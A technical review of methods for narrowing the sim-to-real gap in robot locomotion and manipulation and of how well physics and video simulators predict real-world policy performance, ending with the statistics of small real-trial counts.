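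In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how a leg motor's speed responds to torque at different frequencies. Damping mainly affects the response to slow oscillations and inertia the response to fast ones, while delay causes a phase lag that grows with frequency. A recording of slow motion alone would give little information about inertia or delay, which is why variety in the recorded motion matters.

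With legged robots, comparing simulated and real motion at equal clock times mostly measures how far the two gaits have drifted out of phase. Developers can reset the simulator to the robot's recorded state every few steps, but this requires measuring the body's position and speed, usually with a motion-capture system.

Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, avoid the problem by ignoring the order of the measurements. For each joint, they list the angles, speeds and actions from the simulated runs and from the real runs, sort both lists and average the differences between them. If a joint passes through angles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 radians on the robot and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 in simulation, the sorted lists differ by 0.1 at every place. An optimizer then changes the simulator to reduce the total difference.

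The first test of the method used two simulations of the Unitree Go2 quadruped, with noisy motors and misaligned clocks. At the highest noise level, the method recovered the joints' friction and rotor inertia with an average error of 19%. Comparing the same sensor readings moment by moment gave an error of 86%.

System identification fails when the simulator has the wrong structure. In a second test between simulators, Dao and Fern added a spring to one knee of the target robot. No combination of friction and inertia acts like a spring, and policies retrained in the fitted simulator did much worse than the original policy.

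### Learning a correction to the simulator

A small neural network can model what the simulator's equations leave out. In the spring test, Dao and Fern trained a network that took the knee's recent angles and speeds as input and added a torque to the joint. Policies retrained with this correction did about as well as policies trained directly on the target. But when the two simulators differed only in friction and inertia, the network did not help, because its many weights were much harder to fit than six physical parameters. A developer therefore needs some idea of what kind of error the simulator has.

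The hardware version of the spring test used a real spring tied to one leg of a Go2. Sixty-four runs of four seconds each, just over four minutes of data, were enough to train the correction. The original policy drifted more than 2 metres off course in some trials and failed when commanded to walk quickly to one side. The retrained policy completed every trial and stayed within about half a metre of its target, as measured by hand.

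The method requires a policy that already works reasonably well on the robot. Dao and Fern also tried it on the humanoid Digit, which fell whenever it walked backwards. The recordings therefore contained no successful backward walking, and retrained policies fell in the same way.

Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, learn a correction for all the motors of a Unitree G1 humanoid from 6.5 minutes of walking. The network $\mu$ adds an offset to each target angle before the simulated motor receives it. Training looks for the offsets that make the simulator reproduce the recorded motion:

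$$\min_\mu\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|f(s,a)-f_{\text{sim}}\big(s,\;a+\mu(o)\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the real robot's next state, $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's, and $o$ contains the joint speeds and the differences between target and actual joint angles over the last 60 milliseconds. The simulator still calculates body motion and contact, so the network only has to learn how the real motors differ from the simulated ones.

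Each replayed recording must start with the simulated foot pressing on the ground as hard as the real one did. The simulator produces contact force by letting the foot sink slightly into the floor, and raising the robot by 2 millimetres halves that force. If the replay starts from the wrong depth, the network learns to correct this mistake instead of the motors' errors. Fey and colleagues therefore estimate the depth from the joint and motion sensors. In a test between simulators, the robot survived for 20 seconds in 96.7% of runs with this estimate, up from 49.8% without it.

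On the real G1, policies trained with the correction used 20% less torque at similar speeds than those trained without it. When commanded to run at 3 m/s, the policy trained with the correction reached 3.1 m/s, while the one trained without it overheated the motors within seconds. The correction also reduced the error in the robot's pulling force by 43%. Both kinds of policy could copy a recorded jump, but after further training to jump higher, the one trained without the correction failed on landing. This is what one would expect if the optimizer had exploited errors in the motor model.

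Only the policies without the correction were trained with randomized robot properties, so part of the torque saving may come from dropping that randomization rather than from the correction. The network handles each joint separately and doesn't account for the effect of motor temperature.

Errors can compound in learned corrections as they do in learned dynamics models. For transfer between simulators, Dao and Fern tried fitting their correction networks one step at a time, resetting to the true state after every step. During retraining, the networks received unfamiliar inputs, and some widened the gap they were meant to close. Fitting the networks over 20 steps worked better.

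### Changing the motor to match the simulator

In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) make the real motors behave like the simulated ones instead of changing the simulator. In simulation, each joint acts like a mass on a damped spring that pulls it towards the target. On the robot, a fast controller at each joint calculates how this ideal joint would move and makes the real one follow. The controller computes a command from a rough motor model, uses feedback to correct the remaining error, and estimates friction and load so that it can cancel them.

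Ignoring outside forces, the joint's response at a given frequency is

$$\theta = \Big(1+\frac{\Delta}{1+PK}\Big)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the ideal joint's motion, $\Delta$ is the relative error of the rough motor model, and $PK$ is the strength of the feedback loop. If the motor responds 50% more strongly than the model predicts and $PK=9$, the joint's motion is off by only 5%. At high frequencies the feedback weakens and the full error returns. The method also fails if the motor can't produce the required torque, and strong feedback needs its own margin for delay.

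A real seven-joint arm traced a figure eight five times with each controller. The hand's average distance from its simulated path was 37 millimetres with the factory controller, 4.7 with a tuned spring-and-damper controller and 1.3 with the new one. The comparison with the factory controller makes the method look better than it is, because that controller tries to reach each target directly instead of imitating a soft spring. A developer could reduce that mismatch by simulating the factory controller. The 72% improvement over the tuned controller is more informative.

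Yamamori and colleagues also compared their method with ASAP, an earlier one that uses robot data to learn offsets to the actions, and found that ASAP did not perform substantially better than the factory controller. But the test may be unfair, because they fitted ASAP's correction over a single step, which had worked badly for Dao and Fern.

They also used the controllers on a wheeled-legged robot that climbed a slope and on a humanoid that walked. Neither test included a comparison. The motors on these robots have high gear ratios, so most of each joint's inertia comes from the rotor. With low gear ratios, a joint's inertia changes noticeably with the robot's pose, which the method doesn't account for.

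### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization trains a policy to tolerate the remaining gap. At the start of each simulated episode, the program draws parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction and delay, from a chosen distribution, and training maximizes the policy's average return over these draws. The method relies on the real robot behaving like one of the simulated ones. Even if it does, a high average return does not guarantee success, because the policy can still fail on a few simulated robots, and the real one may resemble those.

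Developers usually choose a range around measured or manufacturer's values. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, for example, the conventional training varies masses and ground friction by up to 40% in either direction, motor strength by up to 20%, and delay between 0 and 10 milliseconds.

A controller designed for a narrow range of parameter values can fail if the real value lies outside that range. Suppose a deviation follows $x(t+1)=x(t)+b\,u(t)$, where $b$ is the uncertain strength of the motor, and the controller applies $u=-kx$. Each step multiplies the deviation by $1-bk$. If the designer expects $b$ to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the gain with the best worst case is $k=1$, which removes at least 90% of the deviation per step. But if the real value of $b$ is 2.2, the factor is −1.2 and the deviation grows in size with each step.

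If the range is 0.25 to 4 instead, the best choice is $k=0.47$. This gain handles $b=2.2$ easily, but on a robot with $b=1$ it removes only 47% of the deviation per step, whereas $k=1$ would remove all of it. A range that is too narrow can therefore cause instability, and one that is too wide produces a sluggish or overcautious policy. In more complicated tasks, a very wide range can also prevent training from producing a working policy.

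Muratore and colleagues describe an automatic method that OpenAI used in 2019 to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The method widened the range of each simulation parameter until the return dropped by more than a set amount. This measures how much variation the policy can handle, but not how much the real robot requires. Other methods adjust the ranges using trials on the robot, which are expensive.

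Independent random changes to a robot's inertia values can also create impossible bodies. For any real object, the moment of inertia about one of three perpendicular axes can't exceed the sum of the moments about the other two. If a part has moments of 1, 1 and 1.9, increasing the last by 20% gives 2.28, which is more than the other two combined. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (Xue, Lin et al., 2026) avoids this by randomizing a factor of the inertia matrix and rebuilding the matrix from it, which always gives a physically possible body.

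A single policy, trained on randomly generated humanoids, ran on seven real robots without further training. Each robot was commanded to walk forward at 0.6 m/s for 10 seconds, five times in simulation and five times on hardware. The error is the difference between the commanded speed and the robot's average speed.

| Robot | Error in simulation (m/s) | Error on hardware (m/s) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
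| Unitree G1, 23 joints | 0.051 | 0.065 | 27% |
| Unitree G1, 29 joints | 0.047 | 0.062 | 32% |
| Booster T1 | 0.052 | 0.069 | 33% |
| Fourier N1 | 0.064 | 0.093 | 45% |
| Agibot X2 | 0.061 | 0.098 | 61% |
| Unitree H1-2 | 0.065 | 0.117 | 80% |
| Dobot Atom | 0.063 | 0.131 | 108% |

All seven robots walked, with hardware errors of at most 22% of the commanded speed. But the same policy's relative gap was four times as large on the Atom as on the smaller G1, although their errors in simulation were similar. Xue and colleagues attribute the large gaps of the Atom and H1-2 to higher gear ratios and looser joints, but did not test these factors separately. The table covers only part of the performance gap, because average speed does not capture swaying or stumbling.

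### Effects the simulator has no parameter for

Randomizing parameters can't create a force that the simulator's equations don't contain. Hong and colleagues studied a quadruped whose knee motor sits near the body and drives the knee through a linkage, while the simulator treats the motor as if it were at the knee. Let $q_1$ be the hip angle, $q_2$ the knee angle, and $J_1$ and $J_2$ the inertias of the two motors as felt at the joints. On the robot, the second motor turns through $q_1+q_2$, so the motors' kinetic energies are

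$$\text{robot: } \tfrac12 J_1\dot q_1^2+\tfrac12 J_2(\dot q_1+\dot q_2)^2, \qquad \text{simulator: } \tfrac12 J_1\dot q_1^2+\tfrac12 J_2\dot q_2^2$$

Expanding the square gives a term $J_2\dot q_1\dot q_2$, so accelerating the knee also pushes on the hip. No values of $J_1$ and $J_2$ produce this term in the simulator, so randomizing them doesn't help. Hong and colleagues instead added the missing inertia and damping to the simulator. When the real quadruped walked in a circle, the gap between its motion and the simulated motion fell from 17.3% to 9.9% of the command.

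The paper on torque perturbation argues that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as keeping them fixed and adding a torque $\tau_{\text{DR}}(s;\xi)$ that depends on the state $s$. The simulator's equations fix the form of this torque, and randomization only varies the parameters $\xi$. The policy is therefore trained for the real robot only if some value of $\xi$ gives the torque that accounts for the difference between the robot and the simulator. If the simulator has no parameter for joint stiffness, no value of $\xi$ can reproduce the effect of a spring in a joint.

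The researchers replace the parameter changes with torques from a neural network with random weights:

$$\tau_\phi(s)=\sigma\,\tanh\big(\text{network}_\phi(s)\big)$$

The weights $\phi$ are drawn anew for every episode and never trained, so no robot data is needed. The constant $\sigma$ limits each joint's extra torque to 50 newton-metres. Half of the simulated robots run without perturbation so that the policy can also learn a normal gait. Because the extra torque depends on the state, it can change how quickly an error grows or shrinks, whereas a random push only adds a new error.

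The researchers trained policies for TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms, and tested them in a different simulator, commanding the robot to walk at 0.8 m/s. They then added a spring to every joint, which no policy had encountered in training.

| Training method | Speed without springs (m/s) | Speed with springs (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomization | 0.42 | 0.00 |
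| Random forces independent of the state | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| State-dependent torque perturbation | 0.83 | 0.36 |

Perturbation clearly helped in this test between simulators, but the policy still lost more than half its speed. One likely reason is that the springs had a stiffness of 250 newton-metres per radian, so bending a joint by more than 0.2 radians produced more torque than any perturbation in training. Ordinary randomization was also a weak baseline, reaching only about half the commanded speed without the springs.

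On the real TOCABI, all three methods performed about equally well on the laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick, every policy trained with ordinary randomization fell, while some trained with random forces and all trained with torque perturbation crossed it. Torque perturbation therefore showed an advantage only when conditions differed strongly from training.

A random network can represent many effects, but it will rarely behave much like a particular spring or gearbox. The developer still has to choose the limit $\sigma$, and too large a value would presumably make the policy overcautious, just as too wide a range does. The researchers continued to randomize delay separately.

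### Adapting from recent history

A policy that can identify which robot it is controlling doesn't have to use the same compromise for every robot. In the example $x(t+1)=x(t)+b\,u(t)$, suppose the action $u=-0.05$ reduces the deviation from 0.10 to 0.03. Then $b=0.07/0.05=1.4$, and the action $u=-x/1.4$ removes the remaining deviation in one step.

Muratore and colleagues describe how Kumar and colleagues trained a quadruped's policy in 2021 to adapt to varying physical parameters. In simulation, where the true parameters are known, one network compresses them into a short code that the policy receives as an extra input. Another network learns to estimate this code from recent states and actions. The policy uses the estimate on the real robot because the parameters are unknown there.

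The method assumes that recent motion reveals the relevant parameters. An error of 0.005 in the measured change in $x$ makes the estimate of $b$ wrong by 0.1 if the action is 0.05, but by 1 if the action is 0.005. Similarly, a robot standing still learns almost nothing about how slippery the floor is. If the robot is unstable, the controller must also estimate the parameters before the control error grows too large to correct.

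As Dao and Fern point out, the policy doesn't change on the robot, so adaptation only selects among responses learned in training. If the real robot had a spring in its knee and no simulated robot did, the estimator might output a high friction value, and the policy would respond to friction instead of the spring.

Many policies now adapt to some extent without separately estimating the parameters. The policy of Xue and colleagues receives the last five observations, and the TOCABI policies use a network with memory. Neither set of hardware tests isolates how much these past observations contribute.

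### Penalizing abrupt actions

Fast changes in the commands trigger the effects that simulators model worst, such as motor lag, flexing parts and play in the gears. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the reward when successive actions differ a lot. They can also penalize the policy network directly when small changes in observation cause large changes in action, and the TOCABI training used both penalties. The second penalty matters because a sensitive policy may act smoothly in a noiseless simulator and still jitter on a robot with noisy sensors.

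These penalties work only if the task can be done with gentle corrections. In the earlier example $x(t+1)=1.1\,x(t)+u(t)$, a penalty strong enough to reduce the gain from 0.3 to 0.08 makes the deviation grow by 2% per step instead of shrinking. At that rate, the deviation takes about 35 steps to double, so short training episodes might not reveal the problem. A developer should increase the penalty gradually and check after each change that the robot still recovers from pushes.

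### What to measure and what to randomize

Even the projects with the most accurate motor models kept some randomization. Fey and colleagues stopped varying the robot's own properties but still varied the terrain, ground friction and pushes. Yamamori and colleagues varied friction, joint gains and the centre of mass when they trained their humanoid. So their results don't show that a better motor model makes randomization unnecessary.

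It makes sense to measure properties that stay the same from run to run, such as motor inertia and linkage geometry, and to randomize those that vary, such as floor friction and payload. Motor temperature is harder to deal with because it can change a great deal over an afternoon but, as Fey and colleagues note, changes too slowly for a few minutes of data to show its effect. Recording the robot cold and again after long use would give the developer a range to train on.

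## Whether a simulator predicts real performance

Training raises a policy's score in the simulator, so a high simulated score is weak evidence that the policy will work on the robot. Developers still want to rely on these scores because real trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of one vision-language-action policy in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work.

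The most direct way to check a simulator is with paired trials, in which researchers run the same policy from the same starting conditions in simulation and in reality. They summarize the results with several measures, and a simulator can score perfectly on one and badly on another.

### Ranking policies and predicting their success rates

Suppose a developer tests five policies on a robot and in a simulator:

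| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | +45 |
| B | 30% | 65% | +35 |
| C | 50% | 75% | +25 |
| D | 70% | 85% | +15 |
| E | 90% | 95% | +5 |

Kadian, Truong and colleagues proposed the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) in 2020. It is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores, so it equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope and height. Here the simulated success rate is always 50% plus half the real rate, so the SRCC is 1. Yet the simulator overestimates success by 25 percentage points on average, and policy A, which succeeds 10% of the time in reality, succeeds 55% of the time in simulation.

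The order of the five policies is also perfect. Spearman's rank correlation measures this by correlating the ranks instead of the scores. Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), gives more weight to ranking mistakes that matter more. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, define it for $n$ policies with real success rates $R_1,\dots,R_n$ as

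$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\;v_{ij}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if simulation and reality disagree about which of policies $i$ and $j$ is better, and 0 if they agree. Lower values are better. In the example the MMRV is 0. If the simulator swapped the scores of D and E, each would have a violation of 0.2, and the MMRV would be 0.08. Swapping A and E would raise it to 0.64.

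A simulator is well calibrated if its success rates match real ones, so that policies that succeed in 70% of simulated runs also succeed in about 70% of real runs. Researchers report the average difference between the two rates, which shows bias, and the average absolute difference, which also counts errors that cancel out in the first average. In the example, both are 25 percentage points.

None of these measures shows whether the simulator gets individual runs right. One way to check is to count the real failures that the simulator scores as successes. If each of the five policies had 100 paired trials, there would be 250 real failures, and the simulator would report 125 more successes than really occurred. It would therefore have to score at least half of the real failures as successes, despite its perfect correlation.

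The developer could correct the bias by inverting the line, so that a simulated 80% becomes a real-world estimate of 60%. Finding the line requires real trials, and the correction works for a new policy only if that policy lies on the same line. The correction also doubles any random error in the simulated score.

A developer who only wants to pick the best of several policies needs a simulator that ranks them well. Deciding whether the best one is good enough to deploy requires calibration. If the developer will use simulated runs as training data or to search for dangerous behaviour, predicting the outcomes of individual runs matters most.

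### Replaying real actions

Many developers check a simulator without running a policy in it. As in system identification, they replay recorded actions in open loop and measure how far the real and simulated motions differ. For a run of $T$ steps, the replay error is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|x_t^{\text{real}}-x_t^{\text{sim}}\big\|$$

For video models, the comparison is between recorded and generated images.

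A small open-loop error can hide a serious fault, and a large one can be harmless, as the three textbook systems at the start of the report showed. Suppose an arm moves at 5 centimetres per second under 50 Hz control, and the real arm responds one step later than the simulated one. In replay the two are never more than 1 millimetre apart, but the one-step delay makes the rule $u=-1.5x$ from the earlier delay example unstable.

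Suppose the real system is $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$ and the simulator wrongly adds a drift of 0.01 per step. After replaying a fixed sequence of 100 actions, the simulated state is off by 1.0. If the simulator instead runs the policy $u=-0.5x$, the policy corrects the drift as it appears, and the simulated state settles only 0.02 from the real one.

The stiff, heavily damped controllers that Bronars and colleagues tested on a real arm had such a hidden fault. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in video models. When replaying recorded actions, an early version of their model matched the real video better than GE-Sim 2.0 did (22.7 decibels against 19.9). They then altered the end points of recorded motions, so that the gripper might miss the object or touch it differently, and three people inspected 160 generated videos from each model. Objects responded implausibly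 to the robot in 48% of the early version's videos, but in only 7.5% of GE-Sim 2.0's. Further training to avoid such defects reduced the early version's rate to 6% and barely changed its match with recorded video, which was 23.1 decibels.

Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, so a model can do well in replay by predicting that every grasp works. Replaying more demonstrations wouldn't expose this weakness, which is different from the missing feedback in the two worked examples.

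In a much larger comparison, Ma and colleagues similarly found that how faithfully generated video followed the robot's actions over a long run mattered more for judging policies than its short-term visual realism. They collected 324,000 video segments from models that over 100 teams had entered in a competition, and chained them into complete runs of 20 to 30 segments each. People graded each run against its real counterpart on a four-point scale that ranks a distorted video with the right outcome above a clean one with the wrong outcome.

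### Physics simulators

SIMPLER, which Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, made simulated evaluation popular for policies trained only on real recordings. They built simulated copies of real test scenes, put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and tuned the simulated arm to reduce replay error until it reproduced recorded motions. To judge the simulator, they ran existing policies in these copies and compared the results with real trials, using correlation and MMRV, a metric they introduced.

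Choromanski and colleagues estimate that preparing such scenes can take months of expert adjustment to close the visual gap, and they note that cloth and liquids are especially hard to simulate. Newer projects such as PolaRiS and RobotArena ∞ automate part of this work by turning real scenes into simulated ones. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboWorld* that these methods still need access to the real scene and a separate step to build the simulation.

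Across the seven humanoids that Xue and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between simulated and real speed errors is 0.82. The simulator was therefore a fair guide to which robots would walk less accurately, although it understated the error for all of them. This is a rough check of ranking, because it covers few robots and compares robots rather than policies.

In a physics simulator, a cup cannot vanish or jump into the gripper unless the equations allow it, an advantage that no image metric measures. Simulator errors come from wrong or missing physics, such as the unmodelled battery limits and motor filters that caused trouble on legged robots.

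### Learned video simulators

In a learned video simulator, the policy receives a generated camera image and outputs actions. The video model generates the images that would follow from those actions, and the policy receives the latest one. A person or an AI judge watches the finished video and decides whether the task succeeded. The developer needs only a starting image, not a hand-built scene, but nothing forces the objects in the video to obey physics.

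Choromanski and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 video generator on robot recordings to predict four camera views from the current images and the robot's planned poses. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot, using five tasks and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People scored each 8-second simulated run. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates were lower than the real ones but correlated strongly with them.

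The researchers also tested conditions unlike the training data, bringing the total to more than 1,600 real trials. They changed the starting picture with an image editor, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects for comparison. For their best policy, the simulator predicted that toys placed nearby as distractions would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. Real trials largely confirmed this, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86. All five policies in this part of the study did badly on unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

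Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) paired every simulated run with a real one in *WALL-SS*. They ran five checkpoints of one policy on six tasks, each from 20 starting positions, for a total of 600 pairs. Annotators scored the outcomes without knowing their origin. Over the 30 combinations of task and checkpoint, the simulated and real success rates differed by 6.2 percentage points on average and had a correlation of 0.93.

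RoboWorld replaces human scoring with GPT-4o, a language model that can read images. Jeon and colleagues ran eight publicly available policies from starting images in RoboArena, a real-world benchmark with its own leaderboard. They generated 4,186 videos of 30 seconds each, and GPT-4o scored the robot's progress from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. Running all eight policies took about 100 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

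The judge and the scoring rule affect this result. When the same judge scored only success or failure, the correlation was 0.901. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, it was 0.944 for the progress score and 0.876 for success alone. The progress score gives partial credit when the video goes wrong after the robot has reached the object, so that the policy doesn't lose all its points because of a simulator error. Partial credit is sensible for ranking, but the progress score is not a success rate, so the correlation of 0.989 doesn't measure calibration.

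*Mem-World* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a memory of earlier camera views so that objects hidden by the gripper would still be there when the camera returned to them. Across two policies and five tasks, its results had a correlation of 0.97 with real success, compared with 0.85 for Ctrl-World, the video model that Bardhan and colleagues also used. Ctrl-World did worst on long tasks. In one run it distorted a fork so badly that the policy could not complete the grasp.

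Two further studies replay a policy's recorded actions and check whether the generated video has the right outcome. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from a real robot, and Li and colleagues use recordings from RoboTwin, a physics simulator. This method tests whether the model predicts the consequences of given actions, but not how the policy would react to a flaw in a generated image. It also can't evaluate a policy that has never run on the robot, because it needs recordings of the policy's actions.

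| Study | Policies | Tasks | Compared with | Policy sees generated images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | 8 | 5 | Real robot | Yes | Strong |
| *WALL-SS* | 5 | 6 | Real robot | Yes | 0.93 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | RoboArena episodes | Real leaderboard | Yes | 0.989 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2 | 5 | Real robot | Yes | 0.97 |
| Jain and colleagues | 2 | 5 | Real robot | No | 0.87 |
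| Li and colleagues | 4 | 3 | Physics simulator | No | 0.96 |

These correlations are not a league table, because the policies, tasks and scoring differ.

The direction of the bias also varies. The Veo simulator underestimated success rates, and Mem-World generally did too. Jain and colleagues also found underestimates with models they had not fine-tuned on their own robot. WALL-SS slightly overestimated success rates. A video model can lose or distort an object, which makes a good policy fail in simulation, or attach the object to the gripper, which makes a bad policy succeed. The average bias depends on which error is more common, and it can be small because the two cancel.

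### Simulated successes that fail in reality

The WALL-SS pairs show this cancellation. The robot failed in 332 of the 600 real runs, and the simulator scored 45 of those failures (13.6%) as successes. It also scored 28 of the 268 real successes as failures. The simulator was wrong about 73 runs in total, but the simulated success rate was only 2.8 percentage points too high.

The effect of such errors depends on how good the policy is. Let $p$ be the real success rate, $r$ the share of real successes that the simulator reproduces, and $f$ the share of real failures that it scores as successes. The simulated success rate is then

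$$S = r\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

In the WALL-SS data, $r$ is 0.896 and $f$ is 0.136. If both stayed the same for every policy, which nobody has shown, the results would be:

| Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Simulated successes that really fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 58% |
| 50% | 52% | 13% |
| 90% | 82% | 2% |
| 99% | 89% | 0.2% |

In simulation, weak policies look better than they are, and strong ones look worse. For a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, most of the videos that show success would be false positives, so they would make poor training data.

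For a very reliable policy, false failures are the larger problem. Policies with real success rates of 99% and 99.9% would score 88.8% and 89.5% in simulation, although the first fails ten times as often. Distinguishing them would require thousands of simulated runs and much more precise estimates of $r$ and $f$ than 600 pairs can provide. Simulators of this quality are useful for separating poor policies from decent ones, but they can't show that a policy fails only once in a thousand attempts.

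False successes are most common where contact matters. In the WALL-SS comparison, the simulated success rate was within one percentage point of the real one for grasping, but 8 points too high for the contact stage. The simulator overestimated the chance of completing an insertion by 12 points. The researchers blame training data in which almost every closing gripper lifts its object. A model trained on such data can learn that closing the gripper means holding the object, and then produce what they call a "magnet-like grasp" across a visible gap. They therefore include failed attempts and human corrections in their own training data.

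The RoboTwin comparison by Li and colleagues used 240 recorded runs from four policies, and 144 of those runs had failed. Their video model scored 12 of the failures as successes, while Ctrl-World scored 26 of them as successes. RoboTwin can recreate a starting state exactly, which makes the comparison better controlled than one on a real robot. But RoboTwin is also a simulator, and the video model was trained partly on its recordings. The result shows that a video model can reproduce RoboTwin's version of contact. If RoboTwin's friction is wrong, a video model that matched it perfectly would have learned the same error.

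### Correlations from a handful of policies

All these correlations rest on few policies. If the eight RoboArena policies were a random sample of the policies a developer cares about, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.989 would run from about 0.94 to 0.998, which is still high. But the same calculation for the Veo study's correlation of 0.86 across types of scene change gives an interval that includes zero.

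Besides chance, the correlation also depends on how much the policies' real success rates differ. Suppose a simulator's success rates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The expected correlation is about 0.95 if the real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, but about 0.45 if they have a standard deviation of 5 points, even though the simulator is equally accurate. Published comparisons often include both weak and strong policies, whereas a developer usually wants to choose between similar checkpoints.

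When results from several tasks are combined, simulated and real success rates can correlate strongly even if the simulator ranks the policies wrongly. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90%, 50% and 10% of real trials on an easy, a medium and a hard task, and policy B in 80%, 40% and 0%. If the simulator swaps their scores, it ranks the policies wrongly on every task. The correlation over the six pairs of policy and task is still 0.95, because the simulator ranks the tasks correctly by difficulty. Mem-World's correlation of 0.97 comes from two policies on five tasks, so it may largely reflect task difficulty.

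The WALL-SS researchers answer this part of the objection by ranking checkpoints separately within each task. The simulator ordered 89% of checkpoint pairs correctly, with an interval from 76 to 95%. Its top-ranked checkpoint was the best one in four of the six tasks. Across all six, its top-ranked checkpoint was on average 2.5 points worse than the best one, and 10 points worse in the worst case. This gap is more informative for choosing a checkpoint than the overall correlation of 0.93, because it measures how much performance a developer would lose by trusting the simulator.

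Individual paired outcomes also provide more evidence than a few averages. Six hundred pairs give a fairly precise estimate of the false-success rate for those checkpoints (9 to 19%). But the checkpoints all belong to the same policy model and probably share many behaviors, so the pairs are not 600 independent tests of how well the simulator would predict a different policy's performance. Jeon and colleagues found that their correlation rose as they added trials. Extra trials make each policy's score less noisy without increasing the number of policies tested.

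### Policies unlike those used for tuning

A more serious objection is that a simulator can be accurate for familiar policies and wrong for a new one. Suppose a simulator perfectly ranks the five policies from the start of this section, and a developer then trains a sixth in it. The sixth learns to touch objects at the edge, where the simulator mistakenly makes them stick. It succeeds in 98% of simulated runs and 5% of real ones. It ranks first in simulation and last in reality, and adding it lowers the SRCC from 1 to 0.40. No test on the first five could have revealed the fault, because none of them grasped objects that way.

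In 2020, Kadian and colleagues ran nine navigation policies on a wheeled robot and in a scanned copy of the same laboratory. With the simulator's standard settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates (SRCC) was only 0.18. The main reason was that simulated robots could slide along a wall after hitting it, and policies had learned to use this as a shortcut. Changing the simulator's settings raised the SRCC to 0.84.

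The same danger is milder when a developer uses the simulator only to select policies. Keeping the best of 100 checkpoints favours those whose scores the simulator overestimates, as in the earlier example of ten equally fast gaits.

Several of the video studies also tuned their simulators on data similar to the test conditions. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned both their policies and their video model on 50 demonstrations of each test task. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their video model on 50 runs per task from one of the two policies they later evaluated. Such tuning is reasonable if the developer will test similar policies on the same tasks, but it makes the correlations between simulated and real performance weak evidence about other policies.

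Some evidence suggests that a simulator can be accurate for policies and scenes outside its training data. RoboWorld's video model was trained on DROID, a large set of recordings of human-operated arms, and not on runs by the policies in the RoboArena test. It still ranked those policies well in new scenes. In another test, Jeon and colleagues edited starting images to look like places such as a mine tunnel or a spacecraft, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. This shows that the ranking hardly changed when the background did, but it can't show whether the ranking would be right in those places, because no one had run the policies there.

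The Veo study also used edited scenes to look for unsafe behaviour, which depends less on calibration. The researchers found unsafe behaviour in simulation and then recreated some of the scenes with props. In one simulated run, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. A developer can check a simulated failure on hardware, so false alarms waste time but do no harm. The search can't rule out dangerous behaviour that it doesn't find.

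A developer can reduce the risk of misranking by testing the simulator on kinds of policies that were not used to tune it, and on altered actions such as near misses. A second simulator, built differently, can reveal that a policy exploits the first, unless both lack the same physical effect. A simulator's score should be given little weight for a policy trained inside it. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on successful runs generated by Mem-World, they measured the improvement on the real arm, where average success on three long tasks rose from 58% to 72%.

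None of these checks replaces paired trials with the new policy. Even a few trials can expose a large error, especially if the developer picks starting positions where the policy succeeds in simulation in an unusual way, such as by grasping an object at its edge.

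## What a limited number of real trials can establish

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, put the usual number of real trials at 10 to 60 per setting, because people have to reset the scene after each one. A policy that fails fairly often can still succeed in every one of that many trials.

### A perfect score in 20 trials

If trials are independent and the true success rate is $p$, a policy succeeds 20 times in a row with probability $p^{20}$. The lowest success rate that the record supports at 95% confidence is the one at which this probability is 5%:

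$$p^{20}=0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$$

If a controller succeeds in all 20 of 20 trials, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its success rate is only about 86%. A two-sided 95% interval starts lower, at 83%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. With 18 successes in 20 trials, the one-sided limit falls to 72%.

The table shows how many trials a developer needs to support a given success rate at 95% confidence (one-sided).

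| Success rate to support | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
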